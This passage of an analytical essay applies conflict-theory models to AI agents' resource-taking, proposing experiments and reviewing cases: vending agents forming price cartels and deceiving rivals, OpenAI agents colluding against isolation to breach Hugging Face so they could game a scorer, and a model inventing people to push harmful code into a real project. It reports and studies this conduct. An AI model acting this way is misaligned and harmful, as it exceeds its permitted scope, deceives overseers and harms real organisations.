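The Tullock contest is closer to the conflict model. Contestants spend effort to win a prize, and their chances follow the ratio form. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, looked for published comparisons of language models and people in strategic games and found 15 studies. They covered bargaining, cooperation, coordination and auctions, but none covered Tullock contests or all-pay auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and every bidder pays. No such study seems to have appeared since. Researchers have therefore hardly tested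 the ratio form, which is central to conflict theory, on language models.

A test would be easy to run because the correct answers are known. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the equilibrium for any number of contestants, even when they value the prize differently. If all contestants value it at 100, each should spend 25 when there are two of them and 16 when there are five. If there are two contestants and one values it at 100 and the other at 50, they should spend about 22 and 11, respectively.

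Teo argues that language models reproduce solutions to well-known games from their training text without working them out, and that they will make errors of their own in unfamiliar games. His paper is theoretical and he has not yet tested this claim on contests, but the claim is a reason to include the unequal case and some unusual contest formulas. A model that spends 25 in the textbook contest but is far from the solution in the others has probably remembered the answer, so its response to m in the textbook case would be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

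### Calculating payoffs by simulation

The choice model requires the difference in payoff between taking and producing, which is hard to specify when a robbery today may lead to revenge next week. In empirical game-theoretic analysis, researchers can avoid this problem by running a simulation under many combinations of strategies and recording what each agent earns. They then treat the resulting table of payoffs as a game and use a computer to find the equilibrium.

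*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the Amu Darya basin in Central Asia. In each of 100 simulated years, nine farming households along the river decided how many fields to irrigate. Water that upstream farmers used never reached those downstream or the lake where the households fished. In some versions, language models chose the number of fields. In another, an expert wrote a detailed payoff function and a conventional program solved for the equilibrium.

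In the equilibrium with purely self-interested payoffs, the poorest household owed 246 and the richest had 3,310. With a tax on irrigation added, the poorest had 4,042 and the richest 4,620. When DeepSeek-R1 chose the fields directly, the poorest household owed 7,133 under self-interested instructions and 1,204 under altruistic ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that changing payoffs works better than changing prompts.

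The comparison does not support that conclusion about language models. The solver calculated the irrigation levels under the tax as an equilibrium response to the payoffs, so no language model had to respond to them. A fair comparison would show the tax to the same language models that received the altruistic instructions.

The method is still valuable for providing benchmarks. In one version, the language models kept irrigating at a loss and never chose zero fields, even as their debts grew. The solver stopped irrigating, and its downstream households stayed close to zero. Without the solver's result, an observer might have mistaken the models' heavy irrigation for greed.

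In a sandbox with robbery, an experimenter could save the simulation just before an agent decides whether to rob or farm, then run it forward many times with each choice. The difference in the agent's average later earnings is the payoff difference used in the choice model, including the effects of revenge. This difference depends on how the other agents behave, so the experimenter would have to recalculate it for each population.

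### Whether fitted preferences carry over

Estimates are useful for prediction only if they hold outside the setting that produced them. Language models can be very consistent within one kind of question. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fitted a ranking to each of seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes, on topics such as animals, countries and policy. The rankings predicted an average of 94 percent of held-out choices. But the held-out choices were between outcomes of the same kind, and a model might behave differently with resources at stake.

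Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, come closest to the estimation needed here. They had language models play a public goods game, a common-pool resource game, and a dilemma in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared risk. They then used the choices to estimate how much weight each agent gave to its own payoff, the others' payoffs, inequality and the environment.

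Along with reluctance, they estimated several kinds of imperfect choice. An agent may give less weight to later rounds, look only one round ahead, choose inconsistently between options, repeat its last action, or sometimes choose regardless of value. Leaving these out would distort the estimate of reluctance. Suppose an agent would never rob on purpose, but 5 percent of the time it picks at random between robbing and one other action. It robs in 2.5 percent of trials whatever the payoffs, and fitting a model without such lapses would wrongly imply that it would deliberately rob for a large enough payoff.

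Abels and colleagues found that models fitted in one game still predicted choices in the others to some extent. Preferences measured by 15 standard economic tests, of traits such as altruism and dislike of inequality, did not consistently predict behaviour in the games. Watching an agent in another dilemma therefore seems a better way to predict whether it will overuse a shared stock than asking how it would divide a sum of money. None of the three games includes seizure, so it is unknown whether reluctance to rob carries over in the same way.

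Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, want regulators and insurers to use estimates of this kind. They propose measuring a model's preferences in economic games, retraining it towards stated preferences and stress-testing it before release. The stress test would matter a great deal, because an estimate that fails under new rules would give them a false sense of security.

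### A design that would yield estimates

An experiment could begin by giving an agent a single choice between working for a guaranteed 10 units and trying to take from a neighbour. The instructions would state the chance of success and the size of the loot, and a failed attempt would bring nothing. The expected payoff from taking minus the payoff from working is then the chance of success times the loot, minus 10. The experimenter would test five values of this difference, from 0 to 40 units, and produce each with two combinations of chance and loot.

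| Payoff difference | Loot at a 50% chance of success | Loot at an 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 25 |
| 20 | 60 | 37.5 |
| 30 | 80 | 50 |
| 40 | 100 | 62.5 |

If the agent takes equally often in both columns of a row, average payoff adequately summarizes what it responds to. If it takes more often at the better odds, it is risk-averse, as Buchanan and Foster's results suggest it will be, and the formula needs another term. Some trials should also change the wage, because an agent may respond differently to a lower wage than to larger loot.

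Each row would have 200 trials, made up of five repetitions of each combination of ten wordings, two menu orders and two levels of odds. Consider an agent with a b of 0.1 that chooses to take in half of its trials when the difference is 20 units. A thousand independent trials would estimate that point to within about 1.5 units, and b to within about 0.012, with 95 percent confidence. Differences between wordings would widen these margins, and the experimenter should report by how much.

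The same trials would then run with an abandoned store instead of the neighbour. The payoffs are identical but nobody loses anything, so the difference in k between the two versions measures reluctance to take from someone. Any k that remains with the abandoned store must come from something else, such as a preference for working or for the safer-looking option.

A second experiment would let the agent choose its fighting effort, as in the worked example where two agents have 100 units each. The experimenter would set m at 0.5, 1 and 2. Four kinds of agent, each facing an opponent of its own kind, would put these amounts into fighting:

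| Agent | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and unscrupulous | 33 | 50 | 67 |
| Reluctant, counting each unit of fighting as a loss of a further half unit | 20 | 33 | 50 |
| Unscrupulous, but believes m is half its true value | 20 | 33 | 50 |
| Ignores m | 33 | 33 | 33 |

Varying decisiveness, m, can reveal that an agent ignores it, but cannot distinguish an agent that is reluctant to fight from one that misjudges the odds. If a reluctant agent counts each unit of fighting as a further loss of c, it puts 100m/(m + 1 + 2c) units into fighting. An agent without this reluctance that believes decisiveness is m/(1 + 2c) chooses exactly the same amount for every m, so more trials would not distinguish the two.

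The experimenter can distinguish misjudged odds from reluctance by printing the chance of winning for a range of efforts. An agent that had misjudged the odds should then move up to 33, 50 and 67 units, while a reluctant one should stay where it was. As a second check, the experimenter could ask agents to state their chances before they choose, in separate trials because the question may change their behaviour. A version modelled on Carter and Anderton, with one agent defending and the other attacking, would show whether agents arm to protect themselves or to rob.

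The method also needs a test on a case with a known answer. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices closely matched the target. An experimenter could do the same with reluctance, training one copy of a model to take only when the gain exceeds 15 units and another to take only when it exceeds 30. The experimenter could then check whether estimates from the trials match those thresholds. If they did not, the estimates for ordinary models could not be trusted either.

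The last step is to predict behaviour in a world the agents have not yet played, with several agents, farming, robbery, a new story and a different contest formula. The experimenter would publish the predicted taking rate, as a share of actions, before running the simulation. The baseline forecast would be that each model takes as often as it did on average in the earlier trials. If predictions based on the estimates of b and k are no more accurate than this baseline, the estimates should not be used in a conflict model.

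## Whether agents with real tools behave as the simulations suggest

The internet is the hardest new setting in which to make such a forecast. By 2026 some agents there had budgets to live on and shops to run, and during several tests agents broke into other people's computers. Nobody designed these settings to measure taking, so researchers have to estimate its payoffs and odds of success from logs and investigations instead of reading them from code.

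### Agents that pay for their own thinking

The closest real counterpart to the starving agents in Sugarscape is *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), a study by some of the same researchers. It put six agents online for about twelve weeks without assigning them a task. Each call to the language model uses up part of an agent's budget, and the researchers treat running out as death. Two agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on a smaller Gemma model.

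The agents produced a great deal but earned almost nothing. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Another, called sami, wrote essays, a blog and a small game, and on day 85 a stranger bought its book for $5, the first income any of the agents earned. None could keep running on its starting balance of $600, so from 9 May the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day, at which rate the book sale would cover about eight hours.

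Masumori and colleagues have so far not seen the agents capture resources, escalate in harmful ways or try to escape their containment. Their instructions did not prevent this, since the researchers had deleted a default clause in late April that told agents not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. The conflict model implies that agents this unproductive should have been keen to take resources.

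The agents may have had no good opportunity to steal. People metered their resources, watched them and could stop any of them, and the paper describes no way for one agent to draw on another's budget. The researchers say that the result does not guarantee safety. They also noticed that a model competent at solving the problems it is given is much weaker at finding problems whose solution would keep it running. That weakness would limit theft as well as honest income.

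The agents had to defend themselves. One of them, liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. The agents then took precautions that count as spending on defence in the conflict model: they began to record how far they trusted each contact, and when one exposed a fraudulent marketplace, the others received a warning.

### Price agreements between vending machines

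Running a business gives an agent subtler ways to gain at others' expense. The best-documented case is still a simulation, though it involves commerce rather than gathering food on a grid. In Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs built, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, managing stock, prices and suppliers, some of them adversarial. The headline score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average, according to Futurism, and Claude Opus 5 later reached $11,182, according to the Japanese site TechFeed.

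In the Arena version, several agents compete at one location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In a round on 24 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 ended with 37 percent less than it averaged when running alone, although a single round is a weak basis for comparison.

The agents tried to limit this competition by agreeing on prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Earlier models had also formed cartels, which are agreements among sellers to keep prices up. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors did. The company found no deception by Opus 4.8, whereas Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos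 Preview had deceived others to win. Claude Fable 5 then formed cartels in most of its runs, according to the aggregator Distill Intelligence, so the tendency has not steadily declined in newer models.

Price-fixing is hard to classify as taking, because a customer can walk away. Suppose a drink costs the seller $1, and 100 people buy it at $2 but only 80 at $2.50. Raising the price increases profit from $100 to $120. The remaining customers pay $40 more in total, and the seller loses $20 of profit on the drinks it no longer sells. The seller's balance grows even though it supplies fewer drinks, so a benchmark that scores only the final balance cannot separate production from taking.

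A minimum price works much like a catch limit in the fishery, because all the sellers gain as long as none of them undercuts it. An agent that is good at preserving a lake's fish may therefore be good at running a cartel, where buyers outside the group pay the higher prices.

Andon Labs has also tested agents in physical shops. One agent, Mona, generated 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, according to Distill Intelligence, and lost money on one event. We can't tell from sales alone, without costs, whether Mona produced more than it used up.

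### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took data and access from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigate. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

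OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be attacked in the required way, an unintended flaw in the test. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat.

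OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face, in which they obtained private datasets and database records and ran their own programs on the company's servers.

The agents had already worked out what the flags were, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that Hugging Face's private data would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never set up this check, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the flags they had.

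This is the strongest example for the reasoning view outside a sandbox, because the agents would have had no motive to attack if they had understood the payoffs correctly. Still, they recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and went ahead because they expected it to help with cheating and were inclined to help their peers.

The timing shows the influence of those peers. About 20 percent of the agents on the message board were taking part before one of them confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files, and the share then rose quickly to more than 90 percent. In the logit choice model, this is an increase of about 3.6 in the log-odds of taking. Nobody can say how much of the increase came from better odds of success and how much from the other agents' example or direct requests. Some agents acted as coordinators and assigned tasks, and one researcher noted that training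 had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

Several agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. They also made rules about who could use shared tools, and started signing messages after some agents had impersonated others. An evaluator who watched only how they treated one another would have seen much cooperation. Scores from a shared fishery can miss this kind of taking when there are no outsiders for the group to rob.

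The evidence has weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The other 95 percent or so ran on an unreleased research model, which may behave differently from the models companies sell.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a smaller case in its own work. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. The intervals below use the Wilson method.

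| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions | Share of runs | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 21% | 11 to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 3% | 0.5 to 15% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 8% |

Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.02 for the difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both the test and the intervals assume independent runs, but these runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts, files and public offers of help that later agents found and used. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the table shows.

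In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm and concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped when they had the instructions they needed.

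AISI's figures partly fit the disposition view, because models differed under similar conditions. But they conflict with the one ranking that held across the sandboxes, in which Claude models took little. Mythos 5, a Claude model, was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. None of the survival simulations tested Mythos 5, and a hacking exercise with the filters off is very different from a shared battery, but the older models' restraint was evidently a poor guide to how Mythos 5 would behave.

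Anthropic then replayed the most serious run from selected points, which is close to a controlled experiment. Its report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), appeared on 23 October alongside a second report by AISI. In replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

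Warnings worked only if they came early. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the attack rate fell from 83 to 13 percent when the researchers edited the model's notes before the attack to say that real people could be harmed. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2 percent of replays, and in only 5 percent when it had explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this momentum, meaning that the model concluded from its own progress notes that its approach was already approved.

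If the warning did not change how Mythos 5 responded to payoffs, it raised the model's reluctance by 3.5 on the log-odds scale. The sentence about a game raised GPT-4o's reluctance by about 3.2 in the starvation trials. But GPT-4o attacked less when it had reason to think the situation was unreal, whereas Mythos 5 attacked less when it learned that the victims were real. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that making a sandbox more lifelike always raises the taking rate, or always lowers it.

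The momentum is also a problem for the choice model, which treats each decision as separate. With the same information, the same agent was far more likely to continue after the first step than to take that step. A sandbox would need to estimate reluctance to start and reluctance to continue as two quantities.

What the model believed is also uncertain. Anthropic found that in an earlier incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic also found that the model's actions were consistent with knowing it was on the real internet. Newer models behaved better in the October analyses, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the reason is training or evaluation awareness, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

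### What the agents took, and from whom

The sandboxes and the incidents differ in almost every quantity that the conflict model uses.

| | Simulations with seizure | Hugging Face and AISI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of taking | Energy, food, land or rank | Completing an assigned task |
| Prize | Goods that an agent can use up | Information and access |
| Victim | Another agent | Mostly people and their systems |
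| Chance of success | The experimenter wrote the rule | Unknown, and dependent on real defenders |

An agent's purpose matters most for predicting what it will do. These agents had no balance that would run out unless they stole, and Infobae reports Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5 pursued no aims of its own. OpenLife's agents had a reason to take for themselves and apparently did not, while agents with an assigned goal persisted for hours or days. The comparison is loose because the models and tools differed, but it supports the finding from *The Energy Society* that one sentence about the goal can change what agents do to one another. It also suggests that experimenters should test impossible assignments as well as balances that run out.

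Information, unlike food, can be shared without being divided. If 700 agents split a store of food, each gets a seven-hundredth of it, but all 700 can have the whole of a password or a description of the scorer. Agents that take information therefore have little reason to fight over it and good reason to recruit helpers. Hugging Face still had its datasets after agents copied them, but it lost control over who could see them and had to secure its systems again. A model in which one side's gain equals the other's loss would misdescribe both the takers and the victim.

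These cases also provide too little evidence to estimate decisiveness (m). One maintainer's refusal stopped Mythos 5, whereas Hugging Face's defences failed at first and held later. An estimate would require many attacks on defenders whose differing levels of effort had been measured. AISI notes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

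Several sandbox findings have counterparts among agents with real tools. Peers influenced agents' behaviour at Hugging Face, as they seemed to influence the Claude agents in Emergence World's mixed town. There is also a small parallel to overuse. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's agents used a shared internal software store so heavily on 4 July, before the intrusion, that it failed. The sceptics' view has a parallel too, since broken tasks and a faulty prompt helped to produce the behaviour.

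Killing for energy has no known counterpart. None of these investigations describes an agent that shut down another to obtain its budget or computing power. In the closest case, some of OpenAI's agents pressured others with little budget left to risk their own tasks in experiments that would help the rest. The agents applying the pressure used persuasion on behalf of a group and did not inherit the unspent budget.

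### Counts without a number of opportunities

By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected, as Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports. The figure sounds like a measure of how much agents take, but it depends on several things at once:

reported incidents = opportunities × taking rate × share that someone notices and reports

The number of reported incidents doesn't show how often agents take when they have the opportunity. If no incidents were missed, ten in 1,000 opportunities is a taking rate of 1 percent, while ten in a million is 0.001 percent. The number also depends on how thoroughly companies search their logs, so a careful company may report ten incidents while a careless rival reports none. A rising count may mean that agents take more often, that more agents are at work, or that investigators have started to look.

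The share of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack depends on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers were about 58 percent of the agents on the message board, but at most 3.5 percent of all the agents that OpenAI launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Most of the other agents may never have found the board, and so may have had no chance to join or refuse. The 700 also read one another's messages, so as evidence of how often such an attack begins, they are closer to one observation than to 700.

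Anthropic's own search gives an even wider range. It first covered 141,006 test runs and missed one of four known incidents, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Three incidents in the first set is about one in 47,000 runs, and four in the second is about one in 120 million transcripts. AISI's figure for Mythos 5 was one run in five. All three rates can be correct, because few ordinary transcripts give an agent a hard hacking task, an open internet connection and many hours to work.

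OpenLife reports no observed thefts in roughly 70,000 turns, but most of those turns were probably not independent chances to steal. If they all had been, and the researchers would have noticed any theft, the theft rate would be below about 0.004 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

Incident lists also mix taking with other misconduct. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and perform tasks on random web pages, sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip may have wasted someone's time, but the model gained nothing from it.

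Replays provide the closest thing to a usable rate, because the researchers know how many times the agent faced the same choice. The 83 percent for Mythos 5 applies only to runs that have already reached that choice. If every unsanctioned run passed through a similar choice, about a quarter of the 43 runs must have reached one. To predict taking in ordinary work, a company would have to record how often its agents face such choices, including the times they decide not to take.
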